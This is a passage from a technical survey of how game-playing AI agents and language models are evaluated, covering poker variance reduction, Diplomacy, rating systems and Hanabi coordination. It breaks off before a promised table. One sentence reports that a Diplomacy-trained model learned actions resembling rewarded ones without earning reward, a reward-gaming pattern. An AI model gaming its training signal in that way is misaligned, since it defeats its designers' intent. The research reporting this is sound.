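Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. A strong poker professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.05 per hand. If we assume a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, measuring a player's win rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 10 / 0.05)² ≈ 154,000 hands. Even with that many hands, a player whose true advantage is exactly 0.05 would fail to show a statistically significant win about half the time. Detecting that advantage 80% of the time takes about twice as many hands.

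Ten big blinds is a low estimate. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and found a standard deviation of about 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, which raises the total to about 259,000 hands. They also describe a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. The result was still only on the edge of statistical significance, because with a standard deviation of 13, a match of that length measures a win rate only to within 9 big blinds per 100 hands.

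Longer matches are expensive. A later program, Libratus, played four professionals from morning to evening for 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

### Taking luck out of the score

The simplest remedy is the duplicate deal, in which players replay each deal with their seats and cards swapped. In Kuhn poker, suppose Ann has the king and Ben the queen. Ann bets, Ben calls, and she wins two chips. When they swap, Ben bets his king, Ann folds her queen, and she loses one. She finishes one chip ahead, and the king doesn't explain her lead because each player held it once. Similarly, a researcher comparing two StarCraft teams can test both on the same set of random battles.

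Duplicate deals leave some luck in the score. An equilibrium player in Ben's position calls with a queen one time in three, so Ann's extra chip may mean only that he happened to call on that hand. In longer games, the two plays of a deal can also diverge once the players act differently, so the same cards on the table may be dealt with different amounts of money at stake.

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, corrects for luck event by event. It starts from a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth to a player. After each random event, it adds the average estimate over everything that could have happened and subtracts the estimate for what did happen:

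corrected result = chips won + (average estimate before the event − estimate after it), added up over all events

If Ann moves first in Kuhn poker and always checks, a jack is worth −1 chip to her, a queen −1/3 and a king 7/6, for an average of −1/18. The correction is therefore +17/18 for a jack, +5/18 for a queen and −22/18 for a king. If she wins one chip with the king, her corrected result is −4/18. If she loses one chip with the jack, it is −1/18. Both are much closer to her true average than the raw results of +1 and −1.

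The three corrections add up to zero whatever the estimates are. If someone wrongly valued the cards at 0, 0 and 3, the corrections would be +1, +1 and −2. Bad estimates therefore leave more luck in the score but don't favor either player, and a player can't raise her corrected average by choosing moves to suit the estimates.

AIVAT treats a player's random choices in the same way if it knows the probabilities behind them. When Ben calls with his queen, the method deducts the part of Ann's gain that came from his happening to call on that hand. It also replaces the cards Ben held with an average over all the cards he might have held, weighted by how likely he would have been to play each as he did. For this it needs the exact policy of at least one player. A benchmark with a fixed computer opponent can supply this policy, even if nobody knows how the agent under test chooses its moves.

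In Burch and colleagues' simulations of Texas hold'em, correcting for the cards alone cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips to 21, and AIVAT cut it to 8. With AIVAT, measuring a win rate to within 5 big blinds per 100 hands takes about 25,000 hands instead of 259,000. AIVAT's estimates came from a very simplified version of the game, so better estimates could reduce the number of hands further. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game that a computer can solve, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players followed the policy used to make the estimates, but only 48% to 75% when one of them played at random.

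Provost and colleagues use AIVAT to test language models against GTO Wizard AI over only 5,000 hands each. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 3. An agent that always folded when it couldn't check lost about 65, and GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136. Without AIVAT, a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand would leave an uncertainty of about plus or minus 18, more than the best model's loss. Even with AIVAT, the leading models are hard to rank, because GPT-5.4's loss of 17.8, plus or minus 3.7, overlaps with GPT-5.3's.

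*PokerSkill* (2026) tested three agents, each combining a language model with written poker advice, against the same opponent, GTO Wizard AI. The advice cut the models' losses by 49% to 61%, and all three agents lost less than the poker program Slumbot had. Confirming improvements like these by counting chips would take many hands.

### Game Arena's poker results

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used duplicate deals and many hands instead of full AIVAT, which would need the probabilities behind one model's moves. In Game Arena, each model returns only a move. Ten models played each other in 45 pairings of 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000 hands and 180,000 per model. The table lists each model's result beside its chess rating, on a scale where the weakest model scores zero.

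| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% confidence interval | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 | 933 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 | 1009 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 to 20 | 189 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6 | 0 to 12 | 1297 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15 | −19 to −11 | 1325 |
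| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 | −27 to −10 | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 | 525 |

The intervals extend 4 to 12 big blinds either side of the result. For 180,000 ordinary hands with a standard deviation of 13, the formula gives 6, so the duplicate deals don't seem to have made these results unusually precise. This may be because of how the models played. Most of them put money into the pot in more than three-quarters of their hands, which causes large swings. They also saw the record of earlier hands in each 100-hand session, so their play could diverge even on identical cards.

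Still, the differences are too large to be luck. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of these models at chess and third from last at poker, while GPT-5.2 was fourth at chess and first at poker. Poker therefore measures something that chess doesn't, although this comparison can't separate the effect of chance from that of hidden cards.

Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of poker but only 40 games of chess. A chess game contains many more decisions than a hand, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much more play is needed when luck affects the results. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard deviation over 100 hands is 130, so a player with GPT-5.2's advantage of 47 big blinds per 100 hands would finish ahead only about 64% of the time. GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each of the other models.

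A large sample doesn't remove the effect of the opponents. Grok 4 finished third, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Much of its total came from beating weak players heavily, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

### Are language models better at games of chance?

In *GTBench*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models play ten small games, mostly against a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The score is the model's total minus the opponent's, divided by their sum, so it runs from −1 to 1. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and the board game Breakthrough, which have neither chance nor hidden information, the models scored −1, losing almost every game. They scored close to 0 in most of the games with dice, cards or other random elements, and GPT-4 beat the search program at Kuhn poker.

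Duan and colleagues took this to mean that models are competitive in games of chance. The models may have been better at weighing probabilities than at planning many moves ahead. But luck also narrows the gap between good and bad players, and several details suggest that this narrowing explains much of the result.

Each pairing played only 50 matches. In a game without draws, that is enough to measure the score only to within about 0.28, so a result near zero could hide a real disadvantage. In zero-sum games, GTBench also records who won but not by how much. A Kuhn poker player who moves first and bets every hand without looking at her card wins 11 of 18 hands on average against an equilibrium opponent. If each match is one hand, she would score +0.22 while losing chips on average.

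The exception was Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, where the models scored close to −1. Duan and colleagues say this is because the two-player version involves very little chance. If so, the models lost badly where luck couldn't help them. Their ratings against each other are also suspicious. Mistral-7B, a small model, rated above GPT-4 at Kuhn poker (1516 against 1480) but far below it at Breakthrough (1339 against 1667). Tic-tac-toe, which involves no chance, also produced some odd ratings, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that games this small may not separate models of similar skill.

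The results for games without chance are also out of date. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, extended GTBench into PlyBench and tested newer models on three of the same games. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. At Connect Four, each lost all ten of its games against tree search. They lost after about ten moves of their own on average, although perfect play lasts at least 20 moves a side. Ten games were enough to show this weakness, because a model that wins even a third of its games is very unlikely to lose ten in a row.

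Rada and Lisý also tested whether the models were remembering these games or reasoning. They disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The games are equivalent because the numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every line adds up to 15. Most models played the disguised versions about as well as the original, though two of the smaller ones chose a perfect move 10 to 12 percentage points less often when every number was also raised by five. Disguising a game is another partial substitute for dice, because it makes memorized positions harder to use without adding luck to the score.

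Ludo, in contrast, has dice but no hidden information, a combination missing from the major suites compared earlier. In *LudoBench*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models 480 positions with the die already rolled and asked which piece to move. They compared the answers with the choices of a search program that looks two moves ahead and averages over the six possible rolls. Because LudoBench scores each decision instead of the result of a game, later rolls can't affect the score.

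The models agreed with the search program on 40% to 46% of positions. A player has at most four pieces, so choosing at random would match the program at least a quarter of the time. The average also obscures strong habits, such as DeepSeek-Chat agreeing in 88% of the positions that tested whether to use a six to bring out a new piece, but in none of those that offered a choice between capturing an opponent's piece and bringing its own piece home.

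Jain and Kumar conclude that more than half of the models' moves were worse than they should have been. This conclusion depends on how good the search program is, and the program won only 59% of 200 games against a simple rule that looks one move ahead. Some of the moves that differ from the program's may therefore be reasonable. To check, researchers could use a deeper search, or play out the model's move and the program's move many times from the same position to average out the dice.

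## Can play be scored when there is no single best strategy?

Grading an agent's moves one at a time, as LudoBench does, requires a standard of good play. Two-player zero-sum games have one, because all their equilibria are worth the same. Suppose (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′) are two equilibria, where *a* and *a*′ are policies for Ann and *b* and *b*′ are policies for Ben. If *u* is Ann's average payoff, so that Ben's is −*u*, then

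*u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*′) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b*′) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b*)

The first and third steps hold because Ann can't gain by leaving an equilibrium, and the other two hold because Ben can't. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Equilibrium policies are therefore interchangeable. In Kuhn poker, for example, all of Ann's equilibrium policies lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against any of Ben's equilibrium policies.

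That number is the value of the game. Because it is fixed, we can score an agent by its exploitability, which is how far its result falls below the value against the most damaging opponent. Exploitability depends only on the agent's policy and the rules, and it is zero for every equilibrium policy.

### Bach or Stravinsky

Suppose instead that Ann and Ben want to go to a concert together but have to choose separately. Ann prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky. In each cell, Ann's payoff comes first.

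| | Ben chooses Bach | Ben chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose Bach, and another for both to choose Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favorite three times in five. They choose the same composer only 12 times in 25 and average 1.2 each, less than either would get by agreeing on either composer. If Ann follows the Bach equilibrium and Ben the Stravinsky one, both get nothing, although each is playing an equilibrium policy.

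*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) uses the same payoffs, with opera and football as the choices, to explain why equilibrium is a weak guide to play outside two-player zero-sum games. Equilibrium is also a weak basis for scoring. NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone, is zero when both choose Bach. It is 4 when Ann chooses Bach and Ben chooses Stravinsky, because either could gain 2 by switching to the other's choice. Ann's policy is the same in both cases, so NashConv describes the pair and cannot score Ann alone.

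A researcher could score Ann by the payoff she can guarantee whatever Ben does. The most she can guarantee is 1.2 on average, by choosing Bach two times in five. But this would reward her for ignoring the chance to agree with Ben, and reaching agreement is the skill the game calls for.

### What the label "general-sum" leaves out

With two players, zero-sum games are easy to score and general-sum games are hard, but this doesn't hold for three or more. Ganzfried and colleagues point out that any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a dummy player is added who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. For example, suppose Cleo loses 5 whenever Ann and Ben meet at a concert, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs then always add up to zero, but Ann and Ben face the same problem as before. A constant total therefore doesn't ensure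 that a game with three or more players is easy to score. The three-player stone game also has a constant total, yet Ann's choice between moves that are equally good for her decides whether Ben or Cleo wins.

Diplomacy is zero-sum under both of its common rules for scoring a draw, but the rules give players different incentives. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the two rules. The first splits one point in proportion to the squares of the players' center counts, and the second splits it equally among the survivors. When three survivors hold 16, 12 and 6 centers, the smallest gets 0.08 under the first rule and a third under the second. Under the second rule, the two larger powers can each raise their share from a third to a half by eliminating the smallest.

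Other scores for the same game don't have a constant total. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models, adds the year in which a player is eliminated (or the last year of the game) to the player's number of centers, with a bonus for winning early. Suppose two neighbors divide up a power that would otherwise have survived to 1925 with two centers, and eliminate it in 1920. The victim's score falls by seven and theirs rise by two in total, so the group would have scored five points more if they had left it alone.

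In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the rules because in the standard game nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. No score can therefore show whether all seven players cooperated well. In their version, each player earns points every year equal to its centers minus its military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner. Everyone gains if everyone disarms, but a disarmed player can easily lose its centers to an attack. On a simplified map, Mukobi and colleagues prove that disarming earlier can be an equilibrium that is better for all, provided the others can coordinate to punish a cheat. When two players border the same unclaimed center, they face a Bach or Stravinsky game, in which each prefers the equilibrium that gives it the center.

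Mukobi and colleagues used two scores because either one alone would have been misleading. The first is the product of the players' average yearly points when copies of one model fill every seat, which rewards groups that do well without leaving anyone out. The second measures how much one or two players could gain by exploiting the rest. In ten-year games, with five runs for each model, most of the 2023 language models they tested did well on the first score by disarming together, but did badly on the second.

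The two sides in Werewolf are directly opposed, as long as nobody cares about their own survival. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call the game general-sum, and if each member of the winning side gets one point, the total is two when the werewolves win and six when the village does. But multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change what that player should do, and if each werewolf gets three points for a win, the total is always six.

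This doesn't make Werewolf a two-player zero-sum game, because villagers don't know who their teammates are. Bakhtin and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that the team video game Dota 2 does reduce to one, because teammates share everything they see.

### Self-play in Diplomacy

The best evidence that multiple equilibria cause problems in practice comes from DORA, a Diplomacy agent that was superhuman with two players but unremarkable with seven. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained it by self-play without human games. On each turn, DORA samples candidate orders for every player, estimates the position each combination would lead to, approximates an equilibrium among the candidates, and learns from the result. To find orders it would otherwise miss, it changes the orders of neighboring units and keeps any change that beats the current equilibrium.

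In the two-player variant, France against Austria, top human players could practice against DORA as much as they liked before playing it in 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, which wins about a third of games between equally strong agents. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78%.

The variant also shows that the measure can be hard to apply even where theory supports it. Nobody can compute the best reply to DORA exactly, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents to exploit it. The strongest won 90.5% of its games, which shows that an agent can beat the best people and still lose badly to an opponent trained to find its mistakes. A simpler training method produced an exploiter that won only 77%, so the measured weakness depends on how well the exploiter is trained.

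For the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. If the two agents are equally strong, the lone agent should average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One of the opponents, DipNet, comes from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) and learned to imitate players from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, adds a one-turn search to a similar imitation-trained model. The last agent in the table first trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

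| Lone agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six agents with a human start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 7.5% and 3.2% (between two training runs) | 2.2% |
| Agent with a human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA can't simply be weak, because six copies of it easily beat any lone outsider. A lone agent can also do well against six copies of another, as SearchBot did when it took almost half the points from DipNet. The most revealing result comes from two runs of DORA that used the same method and differed only in their random seed. A lone agent from one run scored 7.5% among copies from the other, and 3.2% the other way round.

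Bakhtin and colleagues take this as evidence that Diplomacy has many incompatible equilibria. The rules make this plausible, because a supporting unit helps only if its order exactly matches the move it supports. Two allies may do equally well whichever of them attacks, but they fail if they expect different plans. A weaker reading is that each run may have settled on habits that suit its copies but aren't an equilibrium, since the learning method isn't guaranteed to find one with seven players. In either case, an agent's results with its own copies don't predict how it will do with other players.

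### Staying close to human play

The 2022 paper reports the team's remedy. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that in games involving cooperation, unlimited computing power wouldn't make self-play sufficient for playing with people. An agent that learned to talk only by talking to itself would almost certainly not invent English. They therefore trained Diplodocus with a penalty for straying from human habits. Each player in the simulated games maximizes

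expected reward − *λ* × *D*(*π*, *τ*)

where *π* is the player's policy, *τ* is a policy that imitates people, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first departs from the second. A large *λ* produces an imitator, and a *λ* of zero produces a pure reward-seeker. The simulated players have a mixture of values, known to all. When Diplodocus itself plays, it uses a very small *λ*. It expects the others to be more or less human and is free to play better than they do.

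Four agents played 200 games without messages against 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game, all anonymous. The table shows the agents and the best-ranked person among the 43 participants with at least five games. The margins are one standard error.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus (stronger penalty) | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
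| Diplodocus (weaker penalty) | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Both Diplodocus agents beat DORA by too much for luck to explain. Their lead over the best people could be luck, as Bakhtin and colleagues accept, and so could their lead over BRBot, which learned the best reply to a fixed imitation of human play. In games with people, a good model of the other players seems to account for most of the advantage, and the more complex training may add a little. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. Three expert players who judged the agents without knowing which was which all chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with.

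Diplodocus did more than copy people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the player Zijlstra, who also worked on Meta's agent Cicero, recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus as Italy, which moved into one of Austria's home centers early in the game. Experienced players often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus ended the game in a very strong position.

Cicero, also from 2022, plays the version with messages. Its planning program uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, then chooses orders. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes messages that fit the plan. Both parts learned from human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' average score and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once, according to Meta's paper in *Science*.

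This result combines two abilities, moving units and talking, which a single score for the whole game can't separate. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication.

### Language models at the board

Language models had trouble with Diplomacy until recently. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested them on a minimal single-player version, and only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish it. Researchers have since tried three approaches: fine-tuning a model on expert play, using models without further training, and training them by reinforcement learning.

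In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play Diplomacy without messages. A player may command many units with about 26 possible orders each, so DipLLM chooses orders one unit at a time, taking account of those it has already chosen. Against six DipNets, the original model scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one by one. After fine-tuning, the one-by-one version scored 29.4%.

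In a mixed group of five agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, Cicero 20.8% and DORA 5.7%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. But Cicero was playing without messages and, in this comparison, without its search. When they restored Cicero's search, DipLLM still won more than a one-in-seven share of games against six copies of Cicero. Such averages also depend heavily on which other agents are in the group. A retrained DORA had averaged 13% in the mixed group that tested Diplodocus.

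Duffy and colleagues tested models without special training in Diplomacy games where players exchange messages. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher. The scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The models also made basic mistakes that led the game to reject 6% to 14% of their orders.

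Giving every model the same opponents, much as Melting Pot does with its background players, makes the models comparable, but the score then measures how well a model plays against Devstral-Small. The prompt also affects the score. Devstral-Small itself won 3 games in 10 as France with the basic prompt and 9 in 10 with one that urged it to attack. Duffy and colleagues used the basic prompt in the benchmark to avoid steering the models.

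Duffy and colleagues compared o3 and Kimi-K2, the two best models, and their results suggest that talking can hide a difference in skill. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points (*p* = 0.021), but with them it led by only 0.65, which could easily be chance. They suspect that o3's friendly relations with its neighbors made it less likely to take their land. If so, a lower score may reflect a model keeping its promises, which some researchers would count in its favor.

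The most recent work trains a model on Diplomacy itself. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed two training runs with Qwen3-235B, of 3,200 games with messages each. The model improved in only one. It earned a point for each center gained, lost one for each center lost, and earned 0.02 for each message sent while players were planning their moves, so 50 messages were worth as much as a captured center. Games stopped after ten phases, a few years of game time. This setup makes training practical, but it rewards early expansion and talk more than winning. Yan and colleagues found that the model also learned to take actions that resembled the rewarded ones but earned nothing.

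### Why poker is kinder to equilibrium players

Six-player poker has been less awkward than Diplomacy in practice, even though constant totals guarantee nothing with more than two players. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, with none of the human game data that Diplodocus needed, and searched for better moves during play. No theorem guaranteed that this would work, but in 2019 Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5 after the AIVAT correction for luck.

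The likely reason is that poker players don't have to coordinate with a partner to make progress, and the rules forbid collusion. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) adds that most players fold after the first round of betting, so many hands soon become two-player contests. Six-player poker may therefore be an easier test of multi-player reasoning than the number of players suggests.

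Three-player Kuhn poker allows a cleaner test, because mathematicians have worked out an infinite family of its equilibria. The game adds a third player and an ace to the two-player version. Ganzfried and colleagues chose the equilibrium policy with the best worst-case result against the rest of the family, and entered it in matches against ten agents that students had built for a class. Every trio of agents played 10 matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards in each order. The equilibrium agent came first with about 281,000 chips, and the best student agent won 254,000. A second equilibrium policy from the same family did almost exactly as well, so choosing between equilibria mattered little here.

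This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The weakest student agent lost more than 950,000 chips, so the ranking partly reflects which agents won the most from a few bad players. An agent that modeled its opponents might have won more.

Dewey and colleagues chose Liar's Poker because everyone stays in until the end. Players hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands, and the others challenge or raise. Their agent, Solly, learned by self-play. In a small version with three digits each, it played 100 hands against two former Wall Street players at a time and won an average of 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15, which is consistent with Solly being no better than they were.

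To look for weaknesses, Dewey and colleagues also trained an agent to exploit two copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit a round against an early version and 0.25 against later ones. With three players, this score no longer limits how much Solly could lose to other opponents, because the other two players might work together against it. The score shows only whether one player could gain by abandoning Solly's strategy while the other two keep using it. Two players who always choose Bach would pass the same test perfectly, but each would get nothing when paired with a stranger who chooses Stravinsky.

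### Ratings and cycles

Without a fixed yardstick, researchers usually compare agents by playing them against one another and summarizing the results as ratings. The Elo system used in chess rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent one number, *R*, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ) / 400))

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. In Game Arena's chess contest, Gemini 3 Pro's rating was 392 points above GPT-5.2's, which on this scale gives it an expected score of about 90%, counting draws as half a win. Fitting the model means choosing the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Bakhtin and colleagues used a seven-player version to rank the players in the Diplodocus tournament, adjusting for the different starting positions.

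The model assumes that if Ann usually beats Ben and Ben usually beats Cleo, Ann beats Cleo by an even larger margin. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The model therefore predicts an even contest between every pair, but in each pair the same agent wins every time.

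Cycles also make a ranking depend on who enters. If a second scissors agent joins, rock wins two of its three pairings, each scissors agent wins one and draws one, and paper wins only one. Rock now ranks first and paper last, although no agent has changed how it plays. A laboratory could improve its model's position by entering several copies of an agent that the model beats.

Game Arena's poker results may contain a cycle. GPT-5 mini lost badly to seven of its nine opponents, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. If either Gemini model beat any of those seven, the results form a cycle.

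Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to remove the effect of copies. It treats the table of results as a new two-player zero-sum game in which each player picks an agent to compete on its behalf. It then finds the equilibrium with the most evenly spread picks and scores each agent by its average result against opponents drawn from that equilibrium. For rock, paper and scissors, the players pick each agent a third of the time in equilibrium, and every agent scores zero. When the second scissors agent joins, the two scissors agents share that third, and every score stays at zero.

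This works because the new game is two-player and zero-sum even if the original wasn't, so its equilibria all have the same value. However, the method discards some results. If one agent beats everyone, the equilibrium includes only that agent, and the others' scores depend entirely on how badly they lose to it. A few lucky games among the top agents can also change which agents the equilibrium includes. Like Elo and α-Rank, Nash averaging can't account for agents that nobody entered.

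### Scoring Werewolf role by role

Werewolf makes scoring harder because a model's win rate also depends on its teammates, so credit has to be divided within the team. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested the effect of the rules by having Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules. The village won 73% of games under the standard rules, because the seer could announce its role at once while the doctor protected it every night. The researchers then stopped the doctor from protecting itself or the same player two nights running, let tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated who spoke and voted first. Under these rules, the village's win rate fell to 57%.

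For the main ranking they adapted the idea behind Nash averaging. From 31,472 games they calculated each model's win rate in each role, and then set up a game with three players:

- two players each pick a model, and each tries to pick the one with the higher win rate in the chosen role;
- the third picks the role, and earns the size of the gap between the two models' win rates.

Suppose one model wins 60% of its games as seer and 45% as a werewolf, while another wins 50% and 44%. The third player's score is the gap between the two models' win rates in the role it chooses, so it earns 10 points for seer and 1 for werewolf. The ranking therefore gives most weight to the roles that separate the models best.

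To solve this game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws a combination of role and models, and no player can gain by changing its assigned pick. They choose the equilibrium that spreads its picks as widely as possible, so that noise in a single role can't decide the ranking. They also give less weight to gaps that might be due to luck. A model's rating is its margin averaged over the opponents and roles that the referee draws.

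Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating, 0.10%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash (−0.36%) and GPT-5.2 (−1.12%). GPT-5 mini was last at −6.78%. Breaking the ratings down by role shows details that a win rate would hide. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost points as the seer, who has to share a secret without becoming the werewolves' next target.

Elo ratings and two voting methods, which treat each result as a vote for one model over another, ranked the eight models identically. The full results contain no cycles, so a method that handles them wasn't strictly necessary. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found about two cycles per sample when they drew random samples of 1,000 games, but only 0.05 in samples as large as the full set, so an apparent cycle in a small contest may be noise.

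They had less success scoring cooperation. They formed all 28 possible pairs of models and counted a win for one pair over another whenever both members of the first won and both members of the second lost. Almost half of the possible comparisons between pairs never occurred, and several of the top pairs tied. A second analysis, which estimates how a team's chances change when one model replaces another, gave clearer results for the strongest and weakest teammates. Swapping in Gemini 3 Pro helped in every role, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini were generally poor teammates. For the models in between, the result depended on the role and on the model being replaced.

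## Does playing with strangers test more than playing with copies of oneself?

Ann and Ben are in separate rooms, each with the same ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point, and otherwise nothing. They have never met and can't talk, so they can only pull at random, which works one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. If Ann and Ben each choose at random among the other nine, they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out, and if both pull it, they score 0.9 every time.

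The game comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Two copies that learn together can settle on any of the nine better levers, say the fourth, and earn the full point in every game, while a pair trained separately may settle on the seventh. Over 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. If tested only with copies of themselves, these agents would rank above agents that pull the odd lever, but with strangers they earn about an eighth as much as those agents do.

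Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes such private agreements useless. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, the relabelings that leave the game unchanged. Two copies of the agent still train together, but the method shuffles the labels differently for each, so "pull the fourth lever" no longer means the same thing to both. The agent looks for

*π*\* = arg max E_φ [ *J*(*π*¹, φ(*π*²)) ]

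where *J* is the team's average reward, *π*¹ and *π*² are the policies for the two seats, and φ is a random relabeling. In the lever game, an agent that pulls the odd lever with probability *p* earns 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9 on average, which is highest when *p* is 1.

This solution works only if Ann has reasoned the same way as Ben. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers share no labels for the moves, they can't agree on a better training method than Other-Play. But if Ann learned by ordinary self-play, she never pulls the odd lever, so Ben earns nothing by pulling it and would do better to guess among the other nine. A test with strangers therefore has to specify what kind of strangers it uses.

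### Hanabi between separately trained agents

Hanabi leaves far more room for arbitrary habits than ten levers do. In 2019, Bard and colleagues took ten agents that had learned Hanabi in separate runs of one algorithm, added an agent from a second algorithm, and had every pair play 1,000 games. In the two-player game, each agent scored 20 or more out of 25 with a copy of itself, but pairs of different agents scored only slightly above zero because they had learned incompatible conventions. One agent used color hints to tell its teammate to discard the fourth card, while another used the choice of color to tell its teammate which card to play. Bard and colleagues also paired the learned agents with the hand-written program SmartBot, which crashed because the learned agents made moves that violated assumptions in its code.

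The collapse in scores is partly due to the rule that a team scores zero once it loses all three lives. Bard and colleagues note that this rule matters much more when strangers play together than in self-play.

Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to Hanabi by shuffling the five colors, which are interchangeable under the rules. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired them. The strongest learning algorithm of the time averaged 23.97 with its own copies and 2.52 with agents from other runs. Adding Other-Play left the first score almost unchanged and raised the second to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether their cards were playable raised the second score to 22.07. Shuffling the colors can't remove private codes that treat all colors alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

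Later methods have almost closed the gap between scores with copies and scores with separately trained agents in two-player Hanabi. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, so that moves can't acquire secret meanings. A simpler method gives IPPO agents extra reward for keeping their choices random during training. In November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* compared these with a different approach, in which a language model writes a program that plays the game, tests the program with copies of itself and revises it for up to two hours. The finished program plays without the model. The table gives average scores out of 25.

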